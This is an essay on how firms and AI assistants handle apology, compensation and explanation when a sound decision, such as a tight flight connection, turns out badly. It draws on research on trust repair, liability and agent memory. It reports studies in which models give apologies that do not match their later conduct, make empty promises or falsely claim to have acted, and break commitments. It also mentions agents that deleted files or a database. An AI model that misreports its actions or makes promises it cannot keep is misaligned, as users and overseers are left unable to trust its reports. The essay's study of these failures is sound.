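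Critics think this confuses causing harm with doing wrong. Michael Zimmerman holds that an unlucky wrongdoer is responsible for more things than a lucky one but is no more to blame. If that is right, someone who did nothing wrong is not to blame for the results, however bad they are. Norvin Richards, in *Luck and Desert* (1986), treats results as clues to how careful a person was. Once we know that the lorry driver was careful, we learn nothing more about him from the child's death. Encouraging him to treat the death as his own doing may then lead him to punish himself, and lead others to blame him, even though he is innocent.

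In practice the two sides can agree on most of what a firm should say. Both accept that the driver caused the death and that he did nothing wrong, so both can accept a statement that admits the first without implying the second. For the missed connection, the possible statements differ in who could truthfully make them:

| Statement | Who could truthfully make it after a reasonable bet |
|---|---|
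| "I'm sorry you missed your flight." | Anyone, including a stranger at the gate |
| "Our assistant chose the connection you missed, and we are sorry for what that cost you." | Only the firm |
| "We are sorry. Our assistant should not have chosen that connection." | Nobody |

The first two express regret and the third is an apology of fault. The second comes closest to agent-regret, because it identifies whose decision led to the harm. Some travellers will still take "our assistant chose" as a confession, which is Richards's concern. The firm can prevent that by adding that it has checked the booking and thinks the choice was sound.

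### Full apologies, partial apologies and denials

In *Apologies and Legal Settlement* (2003), Jennifer Robbennolt tested how different apologies affect an injured person. In her first study, 145 people imagined that a cyclist had hit them while they were walking and had then offered to settle the claim. The offer was the same in every version, but the cyclist's words varied. In the partial apology, the cyclist was sorry that they were hurt and hoped they would feel better soon. In the full apology, the cyclist also admitted that the accident was "all my fault".

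| | Would accept the offer | Would reject it | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No apology** | 52% | 43% | 5% |
| **Partial apology** | 35% | 25% | 40% |
| **Full apology** | 73% | 13–14% | 13–14% |

The partial apology mainly made people unsure. With 145 people split between three versions, the fall in acceptance from 52% to 35% could be due to chance, but the rise in uncertainty is too large to be explained that way.

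A firm that has lost a reasonable bet can't truthfully give the full apology, because it has no fault to admit. These discouraging results may not apply to its partial apology, though, because Robbennolt's cyclist had been going too fast and not watching the path, and the partial apology left out an admission the cyclist should have made. Her second study, with 556 people, varied the severity of the injury and the evidence of fault. Partial apologies did harm when the injury was severe or the cyclist was clearly to blame, and tended to help when the injury was minor or the blame was less clear. That is more encouraging for the firm, provided the traveller believes the booking was sound. However, neither study included a cyclist who was known to be blameless, and the partial apology contained only what a bystander could have said.

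A firm might deny fault instead. *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) compared denials with apologies in two experiments. Participants watched a recorded job interview with an accountant accused of filing an incorrect tax return for a client in a previous job. The accusation was either of not knowing the tax rules, a failure of competence, or of knowingly breaking them to please the client, a failure of integrity. The accountant either apologised or denied responsibility.

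Apologising restored more trust than denial after the accusation of incompetence, but less after the accusation of dishonesty. The researchers' explanation is that people excuse a single error, since even good accountants make mistakes, but treat one dishonest act as a sign of a dishonest person. Admitting incompetence therefore damages trust less, and the apology signals that the person will do better. Trust also recovered better when people later shown to be guilty had apologised, and when people later shown to be innocent had denied the accusation.

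A stranded traveller could accuse the firm of lacking competence ("your assistant can't judge a connection") or integrity ("you put me on that flight because you earn a commission on it"). If the firm cared only about being trusted, it would apologise for the first even when the booking was sound, and deny the second even when it was true. The result on later evidence gives it a practical reason not to lie, but only if the evidence is likely to come out, and a firm that holds the only copy of the decision record may not worry much about that.

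An honest firm should wait for the review before it denies anything. It can then make its denial specific. "We earn the same commission on both itineraries" is better than "we did nothing wrong" because someone could check it. A flat denial also doesn't acknowledge the client's night in the airport. The accountant in the recording was talking to an employer, with no injured client present, so the experiment can't show how cold a denial would sound to the person harmed.

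### Apologies from chatbots and robots

In a preregistered study, Ashktorab and colleagues tested three kinds of chatbot apology. Their 162 participants read conversations in which the chatbot got a booking time wrong, invented a citation or made a sexist career suggestion, then chose between pairs of apologies. A *rote* apology was just "I'm sorry", an *explanatory* one added the cause, and an *empathic* one described the effect on the user. Every apology came with the same successful correction.

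People preferred the explanatory apology overall. They clearly preferred it for the booking time, where the chatbot said it hadn't accounted for a time zone. They preferred the empathic apology for the sexist suggestion. For the invented citation, no preference was statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

About half of the reasons people gave for choosing an explanatory apology mentioned the explanation itself. Of the reasons for rejecting one, 12% mentioned excuses or shifting blame. This was a particular problem with the sexist suggestion, which the chatbot attributed to biases in its training data. Some participants thought it was excusing itself. An assistant explaining a reasonable bet that failed runs a similar risk if it starts with the late plane and never mentions its own choice.

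Research on robots has produced conflicting results about whether a machine should blame itself. One study that Ashktorab and colleagues review found that a robot kept more trust by citing a fault in one of its own modules than by shifting the blame. But *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot that departed from a person's directions repaired trust best by blaming outside causes. Kim and Song found that humanlike agents did better by blaming themselves, and machinelike ones by blaming their surroundings. The tasks and failures differed so much that the results may not contradict each other, but they don't give companies a general rule.

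An assistant shouldn't choose which cause to give based on how the explanation will affect trust. In the missed connection, an accurate explanation would say both that the plane was late and that the assistant had accepted the risk of a late plane.

These experiments involved errors or other failures, and for most errors an apology of fault is true. Webb and colleagues' own experiment is closer to a sound decision. In it, 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the robot refused a request for help because it was getting somebody out of the building, which the player couldn't see. Half of the players saw only the message "I'm busy." The others saw a message saying that it needed to help someone evacuate first. Players rated their trust from 1 to 10:

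| Message | Before the refusal | Just after | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy." | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| The reason for refusing | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The explanation barely reduced the initial drop in trust, but players who received it had almost completely regained their trust by the end. A firm that judged its explanations by the traveller's first reply might therefore give up on a good one too early. However, the robot came back after 30 seconds and worked well for the rest of the game, while a traveller may not use the assistant again. The finding is also fragile, because on a longer trust questionnaire given before and after the game, the two groups' scores fell by similar amounts (6.35 and 5.79 points).

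### Can an AI system apologise?

Nick Smith's list of features of a full apology includes the standing to accept blame, sincere intentions, and emotions such as sorrow and guilt. Nobody has shown that a language model has any of them. Ashktorab and colleagues consider the objection that a chatbot can't apologise because an apology requires beliefs and intentions. They avoid it by studying "quasi-apologies", words that would be an apology if a person said them sincerely. This lets them study what users prefer, but it doesn't settle whether a firm should let its assistant use such words.

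The main argument against expressions of regret from an AI is that they mislead. When a friend says "I feel terrible about this", it suggests that the friend is suffering a little and will probably behave differently. A model can produce the same sentence without either being true. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) tested the connection between apology and behaviour with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or defect. In one version, each player receives a penalty of 2 if both cooperate, but if only one cooperates, that player receives a penalty of 10 and the defector receives none. The researchers told two copies of a model how the previous round had ended, let each decide whether to apologise, showed each the other's decision, and then asked for the next move.

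Claude Opus 4.8 apologised even after both sides had cooperated. Mistral Large 3 apologised after the other side had exploited it, and then defected even when its opponent cooperated. In a second experiment, a model could take on part of its opponent's penalty as compensation. After one side had defected, apologies with compensation from GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro led to mutual cooperation, but those from Claude and Mistral did not. The models never played the rounds they apologised for, so this is a weak test of remorse. But it shows that a model's apology can be an unreliable sign of whether it did anything wrong and of what it will do next, much like the confessions of the agents that deleted files.

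On the other hand, an apology arguably does more than report a feeling. Without feeling anything, an assistant can state the facts: "I booked the connection you missed, and you spent the night in the airport because of it." A letter from a bank can likewise express regret when nobody thinks the bank is sad. The letter means something because the company behind it can answer questions and pay. Many users already seem to think about chatbots this way. When Ashktorab and colleagues asked participants how responsible chatbots are for their actions, about 31% of the explanations pointed to the people who build or use them. AI agents also can't be held legally responsible under existing US law, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026).

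This reply works only for words that the firm stands behind. It supports "we are sorry for what that cost you", but not "I feel awful" or "I haven't stopped thinking about it". If the assistant is the first to speak, at the gate and before any review, it can stick to facts: "You have missed the connection I booked. I'm looking for the next flight." The firm can express regret once it has checked the booking:

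> Our assistant chose the connection you missed. We have checked the booking and think it was a sound choice, but it left you stranded overnight, and we are sorry for that. Ana Ruiz, who did the check, can answer your questions.

Being this strict has a drawback, because some users may like warm words even when they know there is no feeling behind them. In the study of 162 people, those who thought chatbots had less agency were *more* likely to prefer empathic apologies. A firm can satisfy these users by describing the harm accurately, without making claims about the assistant's inner life.

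### Paying without fault

Agent-regret often leads people to offer help, which they can do without admitting fault. Some countries have built the same idea into law. New Zealand has run a public accident scheme since 1974 that covers injuries regardless of who caused them. It pays for treatment and up to 80% of lost earnings, and in return people generally can't sue for compensation. Levies on employers, workers and vehicle owners fund much of the scheme, and taxes fund the rest. Until 2005, patients injured by medical treatment usually had to show either that someone had made an error or that the complication was rare and severe. Parliament dropped that test, so most patients no longer need a finding against their doctor to get help.

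The US vaccine-injury programme, which began in 1988, covers something closer to a reasonable bet. Vaccination is a good bet for almost everyone, but it seriously injures a very small number of people. An injured person has to connect the injury to the vaccine but doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. The awards come from a tax on vaccines of 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents, so everyone who is vaccinated contributes a little towards substantial payments for the few who are injured. This avoids the result that Endörfer called callous, in which someone who is badly hurt gets almost nothing.

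A booking firm could do the same on a small scale. Suppose each traveller on a tight connection pays $150 of the $300 saving into a fund, and the fund pays $1,500 to anyone who misses the flight. With 200 bookings and 20 misses, it takes in $30,000 and pays out $30,000. Every traveller ends up $150 ahead, including those who spend the night in the airport. (Running costs would take some of this, and $1,500 still doesn't replace a missed funeral.)

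Who covers a shortfall also matters. If 35 travellers miss their flights, the fund owes $52,500 and is $22,500 short. A firm that has promised to make up the difference pays for its own bad estimate, so it has a strong reason to get the odds right. But if the firm had to pay for every miss and received none of the savings, each tight connection would cost it $150 on average. It would soon book everyone on the comfortable layover, and the travellers would lose $300 each.

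The fund would also reveal bets that look good only when someone's losses are left out. Covering the colleague's loss too, for example, would take a contribution larger than the $300 saving, so the traveller would be better off taking the layover.

Compensation can't replace an explanation. Ashktorab and colleagues cite research in which an apology with an acknowledgement and an explanation did more for trust and willingness to return than compensation alone, although compensation may have produced more immediate satisfaction. The firm should also tell the traveller why it is paying, because an unexplained $1,500 could easily look like hush money. It could make clear that the payment isn't an admission of fault by saying, "We pay this to everyone who misses a connection our assistant chose."

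### Who pays at present

No such fund seems to protect people who shop through AI agents. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) imagines an agent that books a family holiday within its $5,000 budget but picks the wrong weekend and a hotel far from the beach. Every payment was authorised and every company delivered what the agent ordered. Wagman, who founded an AI company, writes that no rule determines whether the loss falls on the user, the AI provider, the merchant, the platform or the payment company.

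In practice, the user often bears the loss. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* quotes the head of an identity-verification company, who says that once a customer has authorised an agent to act, banks treat its purchases as the customer's responsibility. According to Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*, from 24 November 2026 the bank may treat requests made through an outside AI tool as if they came directly from the customer.

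OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a way for agents to pay that requires a security check for every purchase and keeps the card's existing protections for eligible disputes. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) reports that those disputes include cases such as a defective item, and that businesses keep control of returns. Apetrei's *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders* (2026) reports that users still confirmed each purchase themselves in the December rollout. These measures do little to help the stranded traveller, because the airline sold a real seat on a real flight and the traveller may have approved the booking with a fingerprint without seeing the 10% risk.

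In April 2026, American Express promised to protect customers from charges caused by the errors of registered AI agents. *The next generation of commerce*, which sets out the company's terms, defines an eligible error as a purchase that deviates from what the customer approved. The customer must first try to return the purchase where possible. American Express can then cover the full price and other reasonable charges that follow directly from the error, but it may refuse a claim if the customer's request was subjective, such as asking for the "best" hotel. The terms describe the protection as a future offering, but Kiplinger wrote in November that American Express was the only card provider offering it.

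Even once fully in operation, this protection would cover mistakes, not reasonable bets that went wrong. If a traveller asked for a cheap flight home and got one, the purchase matched the request, so the traveller bears the $1,200 loss unless travel insurance or the airline pays.

Wagman suggests settling liability in advance, for example by making whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost pay for it. That rule is sensible for the booking on the wrong weekend, which the agent could have avoided by reading the request properly. It works less well for a reasonable bet like the missed connection, because the only sure way to prevent that loss was to give up a saving worth more than the risk. For such losses, it makes more sense to base liability on who can spread the cost, which a firm that makes thousands of bookings can do far more easily than one traveller.

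## Saying what will change, and when nothing should

Nearly all patients harmed by an error want to know how the hospital will prevent another one, and a stranded traveller probably wants a similar answer. If the assistant made a mistake, the firm can fix the cause and say so, but if the booking was a reasonable bet, the truthful answer may be that the assistant would book the same connection again. That is hard to say to someone who has just spent the night in an airport.

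"This won't happen again" is false for any risk the assistant is still taking. At a 10% risk, a traveller who takes ten more of these connections has a 65% chance of missing at least one. The firm could make the promise nearly true by booking only comfortable layovers, though people occasionally miss those connections too. The traveller would then pay $3,000 more in fares over the ten trips to avoid an average of $1,500 in losses.

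### Choosing what to change

The firm can keep its policy, change its estimate of the odds, change which losses it counts, or have the assistant ask the traveller first.

The policy should stay the same when the review finds that the booking was sound and turns up nothing new. The miss still belongs in the data, but one miss is weak evidence. If last year's records show 2,000 misses in 20,000 connections, adding this one raises the rate from 10% to 10.0045%.

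The estimate should change if the review uncovers a fact that affects future trips. Suppose the airline moved its arrivals to another terminal a month ago, and 18 of the 60 travellers since then have missed the connection. The risk is now about 30% and the expected loss is $450, which is more than the $300 saved, so the assistant should stop booking this connection. Its rule for weighing savings against losses stays the same.

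The traveller may also show that the firm counted the wrong losses. If missing the flight also cost them a day's pay of $400, a miss costs $1,900 in total and the expected loss is $190, so the booking was still a good bet. If a colleague lost $2,000 as well, the booking was a bad bet. Someone who has just spent a night on an airport floor may put the cost higher than they would have a week earlier, so the firm should ask what they lost as well as how bad it was.

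Asking first makes sense when travellers' stakes differ and the answer could change the booking. Suppose one traveller in ten has something like the funeral at stake, worth $5,000 to them. The tight connection costs each of those travellers $200 on average, so asking everyone is worth about $20 a booking, and the question takes only a few seconds to answer. But an assistant that asks about every risk is tiresome. If the risk of a miss were 1%, a miss would have to cost more than $30,000 for the answer to change the booking, so the assistant could reasonably book without asking.

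### When one failure is enough

A firm that stops booking the tight connection after its first miss will make about ten such bookings on average. If it would otherwise have made 200, its travellers give up about $28,500 in expected gains on the other 190.

One failure can still justify a new policy if it reveals new information. A good check is whether the firm would have made the same change if the traveller had run through the airport and just caught the flight. A change prompted by the terminal move passes, because a traveller who made the connection could also have reported the move. A ban on 45-minute connections fails if the only reason for it is that somebody missed one.

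A temporary pause needs less evidence than a permanent change. If the assistant makes four of these bookings a week, pausing them for a week while someone reviews a missed flight costs travellers about $600 in expected gains, which may not be worth it. If an agent has deleted a company's database, a second deletion would do far more harm than a week's pause.

### Lessons that agents draw from bad luck

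AI agents can abandon a good bet without anyone at the firm deciding that they should. Some agents save lessons from finished runs in memory and read them before later ones. If a sound choice fails by chance, the saved lesson may lead the agent to avoid that choice.

In October 2026 Nakayashiki tested this on 11 models in 256 synthetic "worlds". Each world was a routine task, such as exporting sales records, with two tools that did the same job at the same cost. A log showed that one tool had succeeded in 80–93% of its recent runs and the other in 50–70%. The gap was wide enough that one more result could never make the worse tool the better choice. The experiment then had three steps:

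1. A scripted agent used one of the tools, and the experiment assigned it either a success or a passing fault.
2. A model read an account of the run and wrote a lesson, following the instructions of ReasoningBank, a published method for giving agents a memory.
3. A fresh session of the same model saw the log, the result of the last run and one saved note, and named the tool it would call first.

The models gave 90,084 valid answers. After a chance failure of the better tool, their choices depended heavily on the note:

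| Saved note | Chose the worse tool |
|---|---|
| Lesson written from the failure | 11.6% |
| Lesson written from a success | 0.4% |
| Irrelevant fact | 0.4% |
| Bare order to use the worse tool | 17.6% |

Neither the failure nor the lesson had much effect alone. Models that knew about the failure but read an irrelevant fact almost always kept the better tool, and when the last run had succeeded, models that read the failure lesson chose the worse tool only 0.2% of the time. Together, the failure and the lesson made models more likely to choose the worse tool, even though the lesson contained no evidence that they couldn't already see.

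In half of the worlds, the log stated that failures were independent, one-off events. The effect was 4.2 percentage points in those worlds and 18.1 in the rest, where the log did not include this statement. Switching tools is a clear error only in the first group. In the second, a recent failure might mean the tool is still broken, so some of the 11.6% may be defensible caution.

The models differed enormously. Nakayashiki also tried two changes to the instructions for writing lessons, and the table gives the share of worse choices after a chance failure under each version:

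| Model | Original instructions | Added note on judging decisions | Same instruction for success and failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
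| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| **Average of all 11** | **11.6%** | **7.5%** | **3.1%** |

ReasoningBank has separate instructions for successes and failures. After a failure, the model must work out why the run failed and suggest ways to prevent it, which presupposes that something needs preventing. One revision adds a note telling the model to judge the decision on what was known beforehand, and to recommend a different action only if the decision was unsound. The other revision uses one instruction for both outcomes and adds, "If nothing about how the task should be done needs to change, say so." This second revision did better on average, but it changes two things at once, so it is unclear which of them helped. Neither revision worked for Mistral Large 4.

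Some of the lessons were sensible advice that the models misapplied. Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that if one backup tool fails, the agent should try the other in the same run. In its next session, the model read this and *started* with the worse tool. An assistant could make the same mistake with "if the first flight is late, look for a later departure", which is good advice at the airport but no reason to avoid the connection when booking. Claude Opus 5.5 called one failure "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)" and kept the better tool.

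A model that resists bad orders can still follow bad lessons. In 1,024 answers, Kimi K3 never followed the bare order to use the worse tool, but its own lessons from failure led it to the worse tool in one case out of eight. A firm that tests its assistant only with planted instructions could miss this problem.

The study tested one lesson, read once, in an invented task with two options, whereas real agents accumulate many lessons and retrieve only some of them. The models named a tool but never ran it. Each model read its own lessons, so the results can't show whether a problem lay in how a lesson was written or how it was read. The most important limit is that none of the failures signalled a real change in a tool. An instruction that stops a model from overreacting to bad luck might therefore also stop it from noticing that a tool has broken or that an airline has moved terminals.

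Firms where people write the lessons should probably take the same precaution. If an incident form has a compulsory box for "corrective action", people will fill it in even when the decision didn't need correcting. The form should accept "none" as an answer, with a reason.

### Unsound choices that succeed

Suppose the assistant books the tight connection for the traveller going to the funeral, without asking about the trip. That is a bad bet, but nine times in ten the traveller saves $300, arrives on time and may be grateful. Since nobody complains, the assistant does the same for the next traveller going to a funeral.

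Nakayashiki also tested lucky successes, in which the worse tool happened to work. Models chose that tool again 0.4% of the time when given the lesson from that success and 0.3% of the time when given an irrelevant fact. The planned test could establish only that the lesson's effect was below 10 percentage points, and Nakayashiki warns that this doesn't show that such lessons are harmless. The most concerning result came from DeepSeek V4 Pro, which chose the worse tool in 8 of 256 worlds with the lesson and in none without it.

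That result is reassuring about agents that have a good log. A model could see that the lucky tool failed in at least three runs out of ten. But the record of the funeral booking would show a cheap fare and an on-time arrival, not what the traveller had stood to lose. Even a random check of successful bookings would miss the mistake unless the record also showed that the assistant hadn't asked.

### Promises and broken promises

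Firms are tempted to promise that a problem won't recur because such promises work, at least at first. In *Trust Recovery Following a Double Deviation*, Basso and Pizzutti (2016) studied customers whom a company had let down twice, first with the service and then with its response to the complaint. Promising that the failure wouldn't recur was more effective than apologizing after failures of competence, while apologizing was more effective after failures of integrity. A missed connection looks like a failure of competence, so the promise is likely to appeal most in this case, even though it would be false.

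Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and lies*, measured how long the benefit lasts. They gave 262 people $6 in each of seven rounds. A player could keep the money or pass it to a partner, in which case it tripled to $18 and the partner decided how much to give back. The researchers controlled the partner, who returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every later round. Before the third round, some players received a note from the partner promising to "always return $9 every round, including the last one".

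The promise raised the chance that a player would pass the money in that round by 58 percentage points. After several rounds of fair returns, players who had received no promise passed the money about as often as those who had, though they still rated the partner lower in a final survey. The promise's initial effect was 51 points smaller when the partner had falsely offered to return $12 in the first two rounds. An apology without a promise did not significantly change how often players passed the money.

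The partner in this game was able to keep the promise every time because returning $9 was entirely up to the partner. An assistant controls which flight it books but not when the plane lands, so it can truthfully promise, for instance, to ask about the trip, but not that the traveller will arrive on time.

*Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) describes a study by Karli and colleagues in which a robot's promise to do better raised trust more than an explanation of its failure did. But in *Robot Broken Promise?* (Nesset, Romeo and colleagues, 2023), a robot that broke a promise lost significantly more trust than one that had given only a general apology. The failures in that online study were mismatches between the robot's words and its body language, which are much less serious than a night in an airport. Still, a frequent flyer who is told "never again"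 will probably see the promise broken.

Better performance seems to persuade people more than any message. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) compared messages a robot could give after a failed delivery. A long explanation that included the steps taken to fix the problem was the most likely to repair trust, but it moved people from low trust to high only 10% of the time, compared with 21% for a successful delivery. Denial was better at preserving trust that was already high, because it shifted the blame elsewhere, but the researchers advise against it when the robot is at fault. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) cites research in which no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored trust after repeated failures. Trust rose above its original level when people were shown that the system had improved.

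When a reasonable bet fails, the firm may have no improvement to show, but it can show its overall results. In 200 such bookings, 180 travellers caught their flights, 20 missed them, and the group was $30,000 better off overall.

### Promises that an assistant can't keep

Even a modest promise, such as "I'll remember to ask next time", can be false from the start. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses its title phrase for promises of later action that nothing in an agent's tools or set-up can carry out. An assistant with no memory between conversations can't remember to ask. If it has a memory tool but doesn't use it when it makes the promise, the traveller is no better off.

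Tang and colleagues gave models 293 requests, such as to set a reminder, call back later or remember a fact for next time. With no tools and no information about their own set-up, four small open-weight models made empty promises or falsely claimed to have acted in 45.9% of their responses. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4.4%, though it also labelled the responses, including its own. Even with the right tool available, every model sometimes made a promise without using it. Telling the small models what they couldn't do nearly halved the failures when no tool was available, but made no difference when they had a scheduler. Checking each reply and rewriting the faulty ones worked better.

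Even a promise the assistant can keep may still need enforcing. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had nine models play games in which each had publicly committed to a move, and the models broke their commitments in 56.6% of scenarios. The researchers had assigned the commitments and set no penalty for breaking them, so the result is weak evidence about promises to customers. But if the firm promises a longer layover on every future trip, building that rule into the booking software would be safer than relying on the model to follow it.

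### What to say instead

If the review found nothing to change, the firm could write:

> We would book this connection again for a trip like this one. About 10 in 100 travellers miss it, so you could miss it again. A longer layover costs about $300 more and makes a missed connection much less likely. If you would prefer longer layovers from now on, you can reply "longer" and we will save that as a rule for your account.

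The first sentence tells travellers what to expect from the assistant, though some will dislike it. The last sentence lets them choose differently without having to show that the booking was wrong. A traveller who would pay $300 to avoid a one-in-ten chance of another night like that isn't making a mistake, even if the firm calculates that the cheaper fare is the better bet.

When something does need to change, the firm should name the change and leave the remaining risk in view:

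| What the firm changes | What it can say |
|---|---|
| **The estimate** | "Since the terminal move, about 30 in 100 travellers have missed this connection. We have stopped booking it to save $300." |
| **The losses it counts** | "We left out what your late arrival would cost your colleague. The assistant now asks whether anyone else is depending on your arrival and includes their loss." |
| **Who decides** | "Before booking a connection this tight, the assistant will now show you the risk and ask whether the saving is worth it. You could still miss a flight you agreed to." |

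The firm should make each change before it sends the message, so that "now" is true when the traveller reads it.

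## Do probabilities earn trust or deflect blame?

An AI system can say "About 10 in 100 travellers miss this connection" to explain a reasonable bet honestly or to excuse a booking made without thought, and the traveller can't tell which from the words alone. Researchers have barely studied what happens when an AI system cites odds to defend itself, but they have tested how an AI's error rates affect people's judgments of a doctor who worked with it.

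### Error rates and jurors

In 2025 Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 US adults to act as jurors in a lawsuit against a radiologist. One group of 652 read about a missed brain bleed and another of 682 about a missed cancer. Each person answered a single question, whether the radiologist had met their duty of care. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided against the radiologist in each version of the story:

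| What jurors read about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed the problem too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI flagged the problem | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI flagged it, and 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Jurors were harsher on the radiologist when an AI had caught what the radiologist missed, but an AI that also missed it made no significant difference. Giving jurors an error rate made them less harsh every time. The effect was large in the brain bleed case, but both drops in the cancer case could easily be due to chance, since about 136 people read each version.

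The error rates may have made jurors better informed. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein suggests that people often think AI "is magic and gets everything perfect", so a doctor who overrules it looks reckless until people learn that it makes mistakes. But the researchers also offered a less flattering explanation, that thinking about an AI's imperfection may simply make people more inclined to excuse human errors.

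The false-alarm result fits the idea of better-informed jurors fairly well. Of the jurors told the error rate, 48.8% sided against the radiologist, which wasn't significantly different from the 56.3% in the version without AI. Telling them the error rate therefore seems to have removed the extra blame for overruling the alarm. But if an alarm is right half the time, there is an even chance that the patient is bleeding, which is a good reason to look again. Jurors might have been less forgiving if they had read that half of the AI's alarms are *correct*.

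The 34% is harder to defend, because it is far below the figure for a radiologist who used no AI. A juror might reason that if such a reliable AI missed the bleed, almost anyone would have. But most scans show no bleed, so even a mediocre detector can have a low error rate on its all-clears. *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* examined a real brain-bleed detector at a British company that reads scans remotely. It produced 69 false alarms and missed 16 bleeds. From the audit's figures, about 42% of its alarms were false and only about 1.4% of its all-clears were wrong, much like the AI in the jurors' story. Yet it missed one bleed in seven. (The auditors judged none of those missed bleeds to be significant, so an AI's miss may still be a hint that a bleed was hard to see.)

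The experiment shows that error rates can change verdicts, but not whether they improve them, because all the jurors in each case judged the same radiologist. A better test would include a careful radiologist and a careless one. The error rate would have informed the jurors if it helped only the careful radiologist, but would merely have made them more lenient if it helped both equally.

Xi and Shroff (2025), in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*, also point out that participants had fewer details than real jurors would. And the case differs from the missed connection because the radiologist was on trial and the percentages described the AI's reliability, whereas the booking firm would be citing the odds of its own decision.

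### Reading the scan twice

Bernstein's group then found that changing how the radiologist worked could also reduce blame. In the 2026 follow-up, 282 people read about a 50-year-old with signs of a stroke. The AI correctly flagged a brain bleed, but the radiologist saw none. Doctors gave the patient a drug that made the bleeding worse, causing permanent brain damage.

The share of jurors who sided with the patient was 74.7% (106 of 142) when the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, and 52.9% (74 of 140) when the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), the second figure is nearly the same as when the radiologist used no AI.

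*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* suggests that the benefit may come from the radiologist giving an opinion before seeing the AI's result. An early opinion is evidence that the radiologist examined the scan independently, so it bears on the duty of care more directly than an error rate does. But Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes that the study didn't explore why the effect occurred. The extra effort alone may have impressed jurors, and two quick glances would look much the same in a written summary as two careful readings.

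Reading every scan twice also takes time, as Bernstein acknowledges in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026). An AI assistant can record its estimate before a booking with very little effort, so the same precaution is much less of a burden for the firm.

### When the AI gives the explanation

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, tested whether an AI's explanation changes whom people blame for harm. In the first of three studies, with 209 people, an AI rejected a job applicant. In the other two, with 406 and 538 people, a hospital's AI classed an emergency patient as non-critical. After a long wait, the patient either received medication or died.

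Some participants saw no explanation, some saw an ordinary one (the applicant lacked experience, or the patient had no pre-existing conditions), and some saw a discriminatory one. Across the three studies, the ordinary explanation didn't change how much people blamed the AI, its developer or the organisation using it. The discriminatory explanation increased blame for the developer and the organisation but not for the AI.

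People blamed everyone more when the patient died, even though the AI had made the same decision for the same reason. The increase was largest for the hospital. A one-line reason may therefore do little to reduce the blame a booking firm gets for a bad result.

None of these explanations cited odds. They were also very short, so the studies can't show that a fuller account would fail. Lima and colleagues warn that developers, who decide what an explanation reveals, could use that power to shift blame elsewhere. They are somewhat reassured by their finding that an explanation alone didn't shift blame.

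No later experiment seems to have had an AI cite the odds when explaining its own failed decision. The closest is a survey of 136 US clinicians in *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026). It described an AI agent whose prescription had caused a serious drug reaction and asked how responsible each party was, from 0 to 5. In two versions, the AI had stated its confidence and passed the case to a clinician, who agreed with the prescription. Respondents rated that clinician 0.16 points more responsible when the AI had stated low confidence than when it had stated high confidence.

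Shifting responsibility this way is fair if the clinician had the time and information to make a real decision. But LaRocco and colleagues didn't test cases where the clinician had too little time. In their study, the AI also stated its confidence before the harm, when somebody could still act on it.

People may also accept an AI's account too easily. In six experiments with more than 2,500 people, Chao and Choi found that participants who lost a workplace dispute thought the decision fairer if an AI had made it than if a manager had. The difference disappeared when the researchers reminded them that AI systems often copy human biases. Dietvorst and colleagues found an aversion to algorithms, but their participants had watched an algorithm make mistakes, while Chao and Choi's had only an impression that AI is impartial. So if a traveller accepts the odds without complaint, that doesn't prove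 the firm's explanation was good.

### Blaming chance

The easiest way to deflect blame with odds is to attribute the whole result to luck. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected political experts' forecasts for two decades, asked experts about their failed predictions. Many said they had almost been right, that an unforeseeable shock had intervened, that they were wrong only about the timing, or that something improbable had happened by chance. Experts whose predictions had come true were much less inclined to say they had almost been wrong.

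In 1983 James Bettman and Barton Weitz found a similar pattern in the letters to shareholders in annual reports. Companies blamed outside causes more for bad results than they credited them for good ones. That isn't necessarily dishonest. Managers plan to succeed, so when they fail, something they didn't plan for is often part of the reason.

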